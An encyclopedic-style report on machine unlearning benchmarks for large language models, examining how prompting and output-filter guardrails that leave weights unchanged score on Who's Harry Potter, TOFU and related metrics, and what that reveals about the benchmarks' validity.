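# Prompting and Filtering Baselines as a Validity Test for Unlearning Benchmarks

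## What unlearning benchmarks measure and why filters are used to test them

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose particular data or knowledge while keeping the rest of what it learned. For large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, researchers usually judge an unlearning method by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions about both material the model should have lost and material it should still know. From 2024 on, several groups tested these benchmarks with a simple control. They left the model unchanged, placed a short instruction or a filter around it, and computed the same scores. On some measures the control came close to methods that alter the model itself, and on a few it did better. How much this counts against the benchmarks depends on what it means for a model to forget, and researchers use the word in two different senses.

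### Why developers want models to forget, and why they rarely retrain

Deletion requests are the oldest motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that how far this right extends to trained models is still debated. The French data protection authority, CNIL, applies it in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) to any model from which someone can extract personal data, which it treats as the usual case for large language models. The EDPB (2024), the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, advised that an authority that finds unlawful training may order the developer to erase part of the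 dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

Copyright holders have a separate complaint, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft for allegedly using articles without authorization (Xu, Du et al., *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Safety researchers instead want a model that cannot help anyone build a bioweapon or break into a computer network, regardless of who wrote its training texts.

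The obvious remedy is to delete the offending records and train a new model on the rest. This works in the sense that data never used in training cannot have affected the new model. But it discards the computation used to train the old one, and because requests keep arriving, a developer would have to retrain repeatedly, or at best in batches. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, points out that outside researchers often have no access to the training data.

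The law partly allows for this. In an example from CNIL, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. CNIL notes that output filters delete nothing from the model, but it recommends them when retraining would be disproportionate, provided the developer can show that users cannot get around them.

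### The retrained reference, removal and suppression

Formal definitions of unlearning start from retraining, though hardly anyone can afford it. Let D be the model's training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose effect should disappear, and the retain set R is the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on R alone, by the same procedure, and represents the model that would exist if F had never been in the data.

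Unlearning is exact when it produces the same distribution of models as retraining on R would. The definition concerns distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", write the condition as

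$$\operatorname{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is the retrained reference, 𝓛 is the distribution over the random outcomes of training, Dist is a measure of distance between distributions, and τ is the largest distance allowed. Dist can compare the models' weights or their behaviour on a chosen range of prompts, but Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts is not exact unlearning.

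A retrained reference may still know some of what is in F. Bogen and colleagues observe that an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still produce a recognizable Spiderman, because it generalizes from the remaining data. Likewise, a language model can answer some questions about the forget set partly correctly from what it learned elsewhere. A model that refuses every such question may therefore go too far when judged against the retrained reference. Yoon and colleagues make this objection to scores for which lower is always better.

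Forgetting can mean either removal or suppression. Removal means that the forget set no longer influences the model. Suppression means that the system does not show the knowledge, whether or not the model still holds it. Bogen and colleagues treat these as different goals and argue that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model can hold a fact that its outputs never reveal, and a model retrained without the deleted data can still produce text that resembles it. They also find that most unlearning methods for generative AI aim at suppression. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for removal of a precisely specified forget set and use other names for the rest. That usage has not become standard, and this report uses "unlearning" for both.

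In unlearning benchmarks, "forget set" and "retain set" often refer to test questions, which may be only loosely linked to training data or not linked at all. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, has a defined forget set because its designers themselves trained the model on the authors' biographies. WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions to test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has no defined forget set. Nobody can identify which documents a model learned virology from, so nobody can retrain it without them.

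### Methods that change the weights

Weight editing covers every unlearning method that changes the model's parameters, usually by fine-tuning, a short further round of training. Three families of these methods appear repeatedly in the benchmark comparisons.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make each next word of the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this process to make the text of the forget set less probable. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and the model's general abilities can collapse along with the targeted knowledge, so researchers commonly add a second term that rewards good performance on retained data.

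Preference-based training slows the collapse. The best-known version, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the probabilities that the current and original models assign to a forget-set answer. As the current model's probability falls well below the original's, the pressure to lower it further fades. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

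RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) came out together with WMDP. It fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text pushes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, towards random vectors. The later layers then receive little usable information.

Surveys disagree on whether any of these methods removes knowledge. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove it, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression too, because lowering the probability of an answer does not guarantee that the model will resemble a retrained one. The disagreement is mostly about whether to classify methods by what they aim to do or by what they guarantee. On either view, a change in the weights is not by itself evidence that the knowledge is gone.

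### One question through five guardrails

A guardrail is an instruction or filter around a model whose weights stay the same. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds on unlearning benchmarks in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. To see how they differ, suppose a model has learned about a fictional novelist, Clara Voss, who was born in Porto, and her name is on the list of people to forget. A user asks which city Clara Voss was born in.

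The prompting baseline puts a fixed instruction prefix in front of the question. For the Harry Potter books, Thaker and colleagues used a prefix that told the model to answer as if it had never known the series and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. Given a similar prefix about Voss, a model that followed the instruction would say it didn't know or name some other city. The baseline works only if the model follows the instruction, because the weights that produce the answer still encode "Porto."

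An input filter runs before the main model answers. A second model checks whether the question involves anyone on the list. If it does, the system can either return a refusal without running the main model or pass the question on with an added instruction. Thaker and colleagues used the second method on WMDP. Their filter model checked whether a question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science, and if its answer was no, the system added the words "Give a random incorrect answer". In the Voss case, the user would get a refusal or a wrong city.

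An output filter checks the main model's answer before the user sees it. Suppose the main model correctly writes that Clara Voss was born in Porto. The system passes this sentence to a filter model with a question such as the one in the TOFU experiment: "Does the following contain information about any of these people", followed by the names. The filter model outputs "yes", so the system discards the sentence and shows the user a refusal.

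A keyword match needs no second model, only a few lines of code that look for the string "Clara Voss" in the question or the answer and block the exchange if they find it. The check takes almost no compute, but it catches only the literal string. If the user asks where the author of a certain novel was born and the model replies "Porto", the filter lets the exchange through because the name appears in neither.

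The small trained classifier is a middle option between a keyword match and a full filter model. Thaker and colleagues froze the weights of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and used TOFU data to train one extra layer for each forget set that classifies text as "forget" or "do not forget". Given the sentence about Voss, the classifier outputs "forget" and the system refuses. This trains only the filter and leaves the model that answers questions unchanged.

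Three of these checks (the filters that use a list of names, and the keyword match) keep a record of the people who asked to be forgotten. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data, partly because a filter built on a blacklist can change the system's outputs in a way that lets an outsider work out who is on the list.

Thaker and colleagues assumed a mild threat model, in which the person seeking the forgotten knowledge can reach the system only through an interface that returns answers, and asks ordinary questions without trying to trick it. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the guardrail.

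### The logic of the test

A validity test checks whether a metric measures what its users say it measures. Filters can test unlearning benchmarks this way because adding a filter to a model that has learned the forget set leaves its weights unchanged, so any influence the forget set had on them remains. If the filtered model passes the benchmark, then a model can pass without any of that influence being removed, and passing is not enough to show that another method removed it.

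A guardrail baseline is informative only if it does well on both the forget and retain questions. A system that refused every question would get a perfect forget score but fail the retain questions. If a guardrail withholds the forgotten material, still answers the other questions, and scores close to the weight-editing methods, then the scores don't show whether those methods removed anything from the model. This is not a problem for a metric that is meant to measure only suppression. Thaker and colleagues hold that control over outputs can suffice when users have no other access to the model.

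If Dist in the formal definition compares behaviour on a chosen range of prompts, a sufficiently good filter might bring the whole system within τ of the retrained reference without changing the model inside it. Yoon and colleagues nonetheless class guardrails as external filters, not as removal of learned information, because the weights are unchanged. A purely behavioural distance would not detect this. In practice, the filters in these experiments seldom come that close to the reference. A refusal differs from the answer of a model that never learned the information, and a metric that statistically compares the system's answers with those of the retrained reference can detect the difference.

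Research on natural language inference has an older test of the same type. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model that never received the premise. On SNLI, one of the largest datasets for this task, the model chose the right label 69% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%, and the best published system, which read both sentences, scored 89%. The hypothesis-only model beat the guessing baseline on six of the ten datasets they examined, partly because certain words in a hypothesis appeared mostly with one label, so a system could use them to pick the label without any inference. Researchers still use this check. For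 example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also trains a hypothesis-only model.

Both tests use a baseline that cannot have the property being tested. A hypothesis-only model cannot reason from a premise it isn't given, and a filter cannot erase anything from the weights because it leaves them unchanged. The hypothesis-only model exposed regularities in the data. Guardrails sometimes do that too, since nearly every TOFU question contains the name of exactly one author, but they mainly expose flaws in metrics based only on answers. Keyword search is so easy to run that Thaker and colleagues recommend it as a "quick but highly informative sanity check" on new benchmarks.

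### How much rested on a few benchmarks

A weak metric does more damage when many papers use it. In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in the public repository Awesome LLM Unlearning and found that 82% evaluated their methods with a forget set and a retain set of questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Almost half of the papers used at least one of five benchmarks, which included these two and Who's Harry Potter, and those papers drew about 80% of all citations in the collection. The repository reflects its curators' choices, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, so these shares are a rough guide to the field at that time.

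Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) raises the same concern, describing a controlled study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting but changing the questions gave different results. The WMDP paper had cautioned that using its benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", yet Thaker and colleagues counted four papers that evaluated unlearning only on WMDP.

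## Who's Harry Potter: a one-sentence instruction against fine-tuning

The comparison between instructions and weight editing began with the Harry Potter novels. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning could stop Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained for more than 184,000 GPU-hours, from recalling the books. Within five months, two other groups had tried to get the same result by telling the model to act as if it didn't know the books. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so the scores from 2023 and 2024 are now of historical interest.

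### How the fine-tuning data were built

Plain gradient ascent did poorly in Eldan and Russinovich's trials. When a character in the book says "My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's handling of the words "my name is". Lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend tends to promote "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to learn to replace each token (a word or piece of a word) in the books with the one that a model without the books would have predicted.

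They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the novels from passages of the text, each with a neutral substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original Llama-2 model then predicted each next token in a version of the text with these substitutes.

Some Harry Potter completions survive a change of names, so they also trained a copy of the model further on the books. This reinforced model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, even though nothing in the prompt points to the novels. If a token scores higher in the reinforced model, it probably owes its score to the books, and the method marks it down:

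$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\big)$$

Each v is a list of scores, one for every possible next token. The scores in v_translated come from the original model on the substituted text, and those in v_reinforced from the reinforced model on the real text. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, and α, which they set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. The highest-scoring token in v_generic became the training target. Unlearning took about 150 steps of fine-tuning on the real text with these targets. For example, the probability of "magic" as the next token after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 steps.

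Both parts of the method mattered. The reinforced model alone had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. Name substitution alone could match the full method's score, but it did more damage to general abilities. Later papers do not always describe the same method. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) presents the name substitution and *Replay What Matters* (2026) presents the reinforced model, so a row labelled "WHP" in a later table may not be the method Eldan and Russinovich ran.

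### The familiarity score

The benchmark has 300 questions, most of which are unfinished sentences. GPT-4 wrote them from passages of the books, with instructions to hint at the series without asking about it directly. One describes an imposing building in Diagon Alley run by goblins and breaks off before its name. The original model completed it with "Gringotts Wizarding Bank", and the fine-tuned model with "the Academy of Magic".

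GPT-4 also graded the completions. It gave the top grade for names or details unique to the books, and the second-highest for typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt had not hinted at. Lucky guesses and completions that showed no familiarity scored zero. The top grade counted five times as much as the second, which is why Thaker and colleagues describe the familiarity score as running from 0 to 5, where lower is better. Eldan and Russinovich reported an average of 0.290 before fine-tuning, 0.040 after 20 steps and 0.007 after 80, with only small losses on general benchmarks.

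Eldan and Russinovich had doubts about their own evaluation. GPT-4 was an inaccurate grader, so they checked the final model's completions by hand, and they released the model so that others could try to extract what was left. The score also treats zero as ideal, but there is no retrained reference model to show how much a model could learn about the novels from other sources. The few leaks they found, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, required no knowledge beyond what is on Wikipedia.

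### The instruction and the five models

In *I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter*, a workshop paper on prompting alone, Thaker, Maurya and Smith (2024) proposed an alternative that takes much less compute. The expanded version, *Guardrail Baselines*, added filters and two more benchmarks. Before each question, they gave the model the instruction described earlier, to answer as if it had never known the series. They found the wording by trial and error, but used the same text for all five models they tested, including Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-4.

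On Llama-2-7B, the only model that received both treatments, the instruction cut the familiarity score by half, while just 20 steps of fine-tuning cut it by 86%. The instruction worked better on the larger models. With it, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama-2 model, including the fully fine-tuned one.

These last two comparisons change both the model and the treatment. Thaker and colleagues suggest that instructions work better on more capable models because those models follow them better. That is plausible, but the experiment did not include a fine-tuned 13B model, which might have scored even lower. GPT-4 could not be fine-tuned, and it also graded its own answers. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly compare larger models with fine-tuning on a smaller one, so the results do not establish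 that an instruction works as well as fine-tuning.

The GPT-4 result tests the benchmark's validity without such a comparison. GPT-4 certainly knew the novels, since Eldan and Russinovich had used it to compile their dictionary of names. Yet it got an excellent score on a benchmark for forgetting the novels after a single instruction, with no change to its weights.

The prompted models mostly refused to answer. When a prompt described a hospital for magical maladies, GPT-4 replied that it had no information about one. Llama-2-7B responded to a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device with "blinks innocently" and a denial that it had ever heard of such a thing, which counted as a success. In one failure, it first expressed doubt about having heard of a certain potion, then named Polyjuice Potion. The fine-tuned model invented details more often, such as a talking cat and a dragon as Harry's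 two best friends. The familiarity score does not distinguish refusals from inventions, although Thaker and colleagues point out that inventions can be worse for people who rely on the answers.

### The cost to other abilities

Thaker and colleagues also ran Llama-2-7B on four general tests with the instruction in place. The scores are the share of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Unchanged model | With the instruction | After 120 fine-tuning steps |
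|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.189 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.455 | 0.414 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.639 | 0.724 |

The instruction did not meaningfully lower scores on ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions, but it did lower the score somewhat on the easier ARC set. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four endings to an everyday situation, collapsed to below the 0.25 or so expected from random guessing. It seems unlikely that an instruction about Harry Potter took away the model's common sense. Thaker and colleagues suspect that the model is very sensitive to how a question is worded.

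On Llama-2-7B, the instruction fell short on both forgetting and retained abilities. The four tests covered only that model, so the instruction's effect on the retained abilities of Llama-2-13B and GPT-4 is unknown. A developer could limit the damage with an input filter that adds the instruction only to questions about Harry Potter.

### Why the score favours fine-tuning

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, shortly before the workshop paper appeared. They tried two instructions on Llama-2-7B. One told the model that it knew nothing about the series and should answer incorrectly. The other was a plea to respond randomly because the user was trying to hide the model's knowledge from copyright lawyers. Both groups found that instructions lowered this model's familiarity with the series, but not as much as fine-tuning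 did. Adding the instructions to the fine-tuned model barely changed its score.

Lynch and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model a score of 0.09, 77% below the original model's, whereas Eldan and Russinovich had reported 0.007, a drop of 98%. Part of the difference probably comes from the grader, since Lynch and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4.

Lynch and colleagues mainly object that a model can score high on familiarity only by writing words specific to Harry Potter, which Eldan and Russinovich's training targets steer it away from. Lynch's team therefore wrote 1,239 trivia questions with GPT-4's help. In one version the model only had to pick A or B, so it could show knowledge of the books without using their vocabulary. The gap between the original and fine-tuned models shrank greatly. When the questions called for short written answers, the fine-tuned model did better than the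 original.

This weakens the case for fine-tuning on the one model where it had clearly won. Its lead over the instruction came from a score that mostly measures how well a system avoids certain words, and much of the knowledge still appeared in the model's answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning also made the model less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, a loss that the general benchmarks had missed.

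### A different Harry Potter test in 2025

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested copying from the novels in *GUARD*, a paper on a guardrail that blocks forbidden words as the model writes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OPT-2.7B, a smaller and older open model, on 400 passages from the first book to simulate memorization. The original models served as the retrained reference. That term fits Llama-2-7B only loosely, because the model already knew the series well before fine-tuning. The test can only show whether a method undoes the extra memorization.

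In tests of this type, the model continues a passage from its opening. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), for example, uses openings of 200 tokens. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two standard measures of overlap, then compare the continuation with the book. The forget quality gap combines the differences between the unlearned model and the reference on both measures. The best score is zero, and a model scores worse if its continuations match the book either less or more than the reference's do.

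In their prompting baseline, Deng and colleagues warned the model that the question involved sensitive content and told it to withhold related knowledge, without mentioning Harry Potter. Their output filter was hypothetical, and they assumed it would catch every leak, raise no false alarms and replace each offending answer with "I'm not sure". The table gives the forget quality gap for these two guardrails, for GUARD and for some of the nine weight-editing methods they listed.

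| Method | Llama-2-7B | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 3.66 | 1.53 |
| Prompting baseline | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| Output filter | 0.53 | 2.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.46 | 2.73 |
| Preference optimization (training on refusals) | 0.51 | 2.16 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| LLMU (gradient ascent plus random completions and ordinary text) | 0.20 | 2.46 |
| GUARD | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On Llama-2-7B, the instruction and the filter performed about as well as gradient ascent, preference optimization and NPO, while LLMU and two methods not shown here did clearly better. Deng and colleagues copied the weight-editing results from an earlier paper, so a difference as small as 0.49 versus 0.46 means little. They did not test Eldan and Russinovich's method, so the original comparison stands as it did in 2024.

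The OPT-2.7B results are harder to interpret. The instruction beat every weight-editing method except NPO, but it was only slightly better than doing nothing. Six of the nine weight-editing methods ended up further from the reference than the untouched model. The filter did worst of all, even though it was assumed to be perfect. This is probably because "I'm not sure" has almost no overlap with the book, while the reference model's continuations have some. The filter would have done well on the familiarity score, which doesn't compare it with a reference.

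With either the instruction or the filter, Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks of general ability was 0.5617, the same as the unchanged model's. Thaker and colleagues' instruction, however, had cut the model's score on HellaSwag, one of the nine, by two-thirds. The exact match therefore suggests that Deng and colleagues left the instruction out of these questions, in effect assuming a system that always correctly identifies questions about Harry Potter.

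## TOFU: a name-matching filter against accuracy and a statistical test

The Harry Potter tests lacked a proper retrained reference because nobody had a Llama-2 model that had never encountered the books. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. Its benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, includes such a reference model and a statistical test for comparing an unlearned model with it. How well filtering does on TOFU depends heavily on the measure. A filter of a few lines gets almost perfect accuracy, but even an idealized output filter fails the statistical test. A more elaborate guardrail passes the test on the smallest forget set, also without changing the model's weights.

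### Two hundred invented authors

GPT-4 wrote TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. In a first trial, it gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues wanted the benchmark to contain nothing that a model could already know or easily guess, so they then fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and took words for the titles from a dataset of real books. Their prompt also told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question, which later made filtering much easier.

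Fine-tuning on all 4,000 question-answer pairs taught Llama-2-7B about the authors, raising the ROUGE-L overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. The retrained reference is a copy of the original model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Making it takes little compute, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

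TOFU gives two scores. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the reference model on the forget set. Model utility measures how well the model retains everything else, using questions about the invented authors outside the forget set, real authors, and general facts. It is the harmonic mean of nine results, three measures on each of these three sets, so a single result near zero pulls the score down.

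Maini and colleagues left prompting methods out of the benchmark. In their view, such methods may suit companies that build on someone else's model, but a prompt "does not yield any real privacy" under the right to be forgotten.

### Four output filters

When Thaker and colleagues tested guardrails on TOFU, a one-line instruction did not change the fine-tuned model's responses, although the same approach had halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score on the Harry Potter questions. The fine-tuned model had mostly memorized the TOFU answers word for word, which may have made it insensitive to any text before the question.

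They then placed filters on the model's output. They measured accuracy on the forget set as the share of questions the system refused, and accuracy on the retain set as the share it answered correctly. Because the model had memorized the answers, they counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the original text.

| Output filter | 1% forget | 1% retain | 5% forget | 5% retain | 10% forget | 10% retain |
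|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.995 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.925 | 0.212 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier layer | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Keyword match | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

Three of the four filters worked well. GPT-4 had an unusual advantage because it had written the data. Thaker and colleagues point out that a hospital could not send patient records to a hosted model such as GPT-4 for filtering. The trained classifier avoids that problem because it runs on a single local graphics card.

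Llama-2-7B without extra training was a poor filter. It wrongly blocked about a quarter of the retain answers on the smallest forget set, nine in ten on the 5% set and almost four in five on the 10% set. Thaker and colleagues do not know whether the length of the list or the particular names caused this. Length alone cannot explain it, since the filter wrongly blocked fewer answers with the 10% set's list of 20 names than with the 5% set's list of 10.

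The keyword match never blocked a retain answer. Almost every item names only one author, so an item about a retained author hardly ever contains a forgotten author's name. The match caught every question in the 1% forget set but missed roughly 12 of 200 in the 5% set and 32 of 400 in the 10% set. The classifier blocked more forget questions on both larger sets, so Thaker and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the keyword match easily outperformed the other filters.

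The misses probably come from items where GPT-4 did not follow the instruction about full names. Deng and colleagues reproduce one such question, "How has Majumdar's background influenced his writing?" Its answer also gives only the surname, so a search for the full name would find nothing.

These accuracies show how easily TOFU's questions can be sorted by name. They cannot be used to rank filters against fine-tuning, because Thaker and colleagues measured accuracy differently from Maini and colleagues and acknowledge that the retain-side results are not directly comparable. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmark items depend on one another in less trivial ways, for example by asking about a forgotten and a retained author in the same question.

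### The truth ratio and the missing denominator

Counting refusals was Thaker and colleagues' own measure. TOFU's forget quality starts from the truth ratio, which compares how probable a model finds wrong answers with how probable it finds the right one:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here q is the question, ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and 𝒜 is a set of five wrong answers written in the same style. P(a | q) is the probability the model assigns to the answer a, and |a| is the number of tokens in it. The exponent 1/|a| turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that longer answers are not penalized for their length. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training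 data.

One TOFU question asks about the genre of an invented author, Carmen Montenegro. The paraphrased correct answer is that her "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers replaces the genre with Romance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on facts about her gives the correct paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.50 and the five wrong answers 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The wrong answers average 0.12, so the truth ratio is 0.12/0.50 = 0.24. A reference model retrained without those facts might give the paraphrase 0.30 and the wrong answers 0.27 on average. Its truth ratio would be 0.90, because it gives the correct answer only slightly more probability than the average wrong one.

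The keyword filter, when placed around the first model, blocks any text that contains "Carmen Montenegro", including the paraphrase. The probability that a user sees the paraphrase is therefore zero, and so is the denominator. The wrong answers in this example also contain her name, so the ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

Thaker and colleagues found that most of TOFU's paraphrased answers include the author's name, so the truth ratio is undefined for most of the forget set. As one fix, they suggest having the system choose between a correct and an incorrect answer and estimating the probabilities from its choices. They also conclude more generally that an unlearning metric should give a meaningful value for a simple guardrail. The truth ratio does not, because it was designed for a bare model that gives every possible answer a nonzero probability.

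### Forget quality as a statistical test

A single truth ratio says little, since even the reference will favour the truth on some questions and a falsehood on others. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the truth ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference, and compare the two collections of values by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value x, let F_U(x) be the share of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the reference. The test looks for the widest gap between these two curves:

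$$D=\sup_x\,|F_U(x)-F_R(x)|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test. Roughly, it is the probability of a gap at least this wide if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, and the usual threshold for detecting one is a value below 0.05. Maini and colleagues chose this test over comparing means or medians because two models can have the same average and still behave differently.

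The test gives the expected result in clear cases. On the 10% forget set, a Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 authors differed from the reference model with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data were hard to tell apart on forget questions that none of them had seen, with p-values of 0.77 or more.

Its sensitivity depends heavily on the number of questions, though. When both models answer the same n questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give for the threshold of 0.05 comes to

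$$D>1.36\sqrt{2/n}$$

With the 40 questions of the 1% set, the test rejects a model only if the curves are more than 0.30 apart at some point, while a gap of 0.14 is enough with the 200 questions of the 5% set. A high forget quality on the 1% set is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles the reference.

None of the four weight-editing methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on that set, even with twice as much training. Some models scored well on the larger sets, but only after they had become unusable. A model that writes gibberish may assign similar probabilities to right and wrong answers, much as a model that never learned the facts does. Maini and colleagues use model utility to detect such damage, but this doesn't detect a guardrail, which can act on forget questions alone and leave everything else unchanged.

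Thaker and colleagues accepted that their filters would fail the test, "at least not without further engineering". They also questioned whether the test is relevant to their threat model, since someone who can only query the system has no retrained model to compare it with.

### An idealized filter fails and GUARD passes

Deng and colleagues ran the test on guardrails in 2025, using the same kinds of baselines as in their Harry Potter experiment. The table shows some of their results for Llama-2-7B on the 1% forget set. FLAT is a weight-editing method that trains the model to prefer a template reply over the forgotten answer.

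| Method | Forget quality | ROUGE-L on forget questions | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.0 | 0.408 | 0.627 |
| No unlearning | 0.000004 | 0.985 | 0.624 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0068 | 0.482 | 0.599 |
| NPO with training on retained data | 0.0030 | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| FLAT | 0.0541 | 0.451 | 0.613 |
| Output filter | 0.0002 | 0.0 | 0.624 |
| Prompting baseline | 0.0005 | 0.592 | 0.624 |
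| GUARD | 0.1649 | 0.391 | 0.624 |

The output filter was again the hypothetical, error-free one that replies "I'm not sure". Its ROUGE-L score on the forget questions was zero because this reply shares no words with the correct answers.

The reference has a ROUGE-L score of 0.408 without access to the facts, because its wrong answers share words with the correct ones. For example, it answers that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a respected teacher. The correct answer is that he is a civil engineer, but both answers contain the name and several other words. The filter would have the best possible score if lower ROUGE-L counted as better, but measured by distance from the reference, it is worse than every other method in the table and better only than no unlearning.

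It is less clear how the filter got a forget quality of 0.0002. The appendix gives the filter's standard reply but not the probabilities used to compute its truth ratios, which is where Thaker and colleagues had run into an undefined value. Deng and colleagues cannot simply have reused the unfiltered model's probabilities, because that model has a different forget quality. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the filter failed consistently. Deng and colleagues tested it with six models on the 1% set, and its forget quality never rose above 0.0002.

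Prompting failed less consistently. On Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a newer open model, the instruction reached 0.097, above both the 0.05 threshold and GUARD's 0.054. Even a plain instruction can therefore pass the test when it uses only 40 questions.

GUARD, Deng and colleagues' own method, works in three steps:

1. A small neural network decides whether the question concerns the forget set. Its input is a summary of the question taken from the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. Deng and colleagues trained it on the forget questions and on reworded and adversarial versions of them, and it made no errors on TOFU's original questions.
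2. If the network flags the question, the system looks up the most similar item in the forget set. Another model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiment, picks out the key phrases of the stored correct answer, such as "civil engineer". These become forbidden phrases.
3. The original model writes its answer while the system keeps the seven most promising partial answers at each step. It discards any that begin to reproduce a forbidden phrase, or whose latest word is too close to one in meaning, and penalizes those that come near. The model then continues with whatever it finds most probable among the rest.

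When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the system answers that he is unemployed. This is a false but fluent answer of the kind the reference gives. The prompting baseline still answers "civil engineer", and the output filter replies that it is not sure.

GUARD does not remove the forget set from the model. Its second step requires the operator to keep the forgotten answers, which would be a problem if a person had asked for them to be erased. Yet GUARD had the highest forget quality of the methods Deng and colleagues tested on this set with Llama-2-7B, and it lost no utility.

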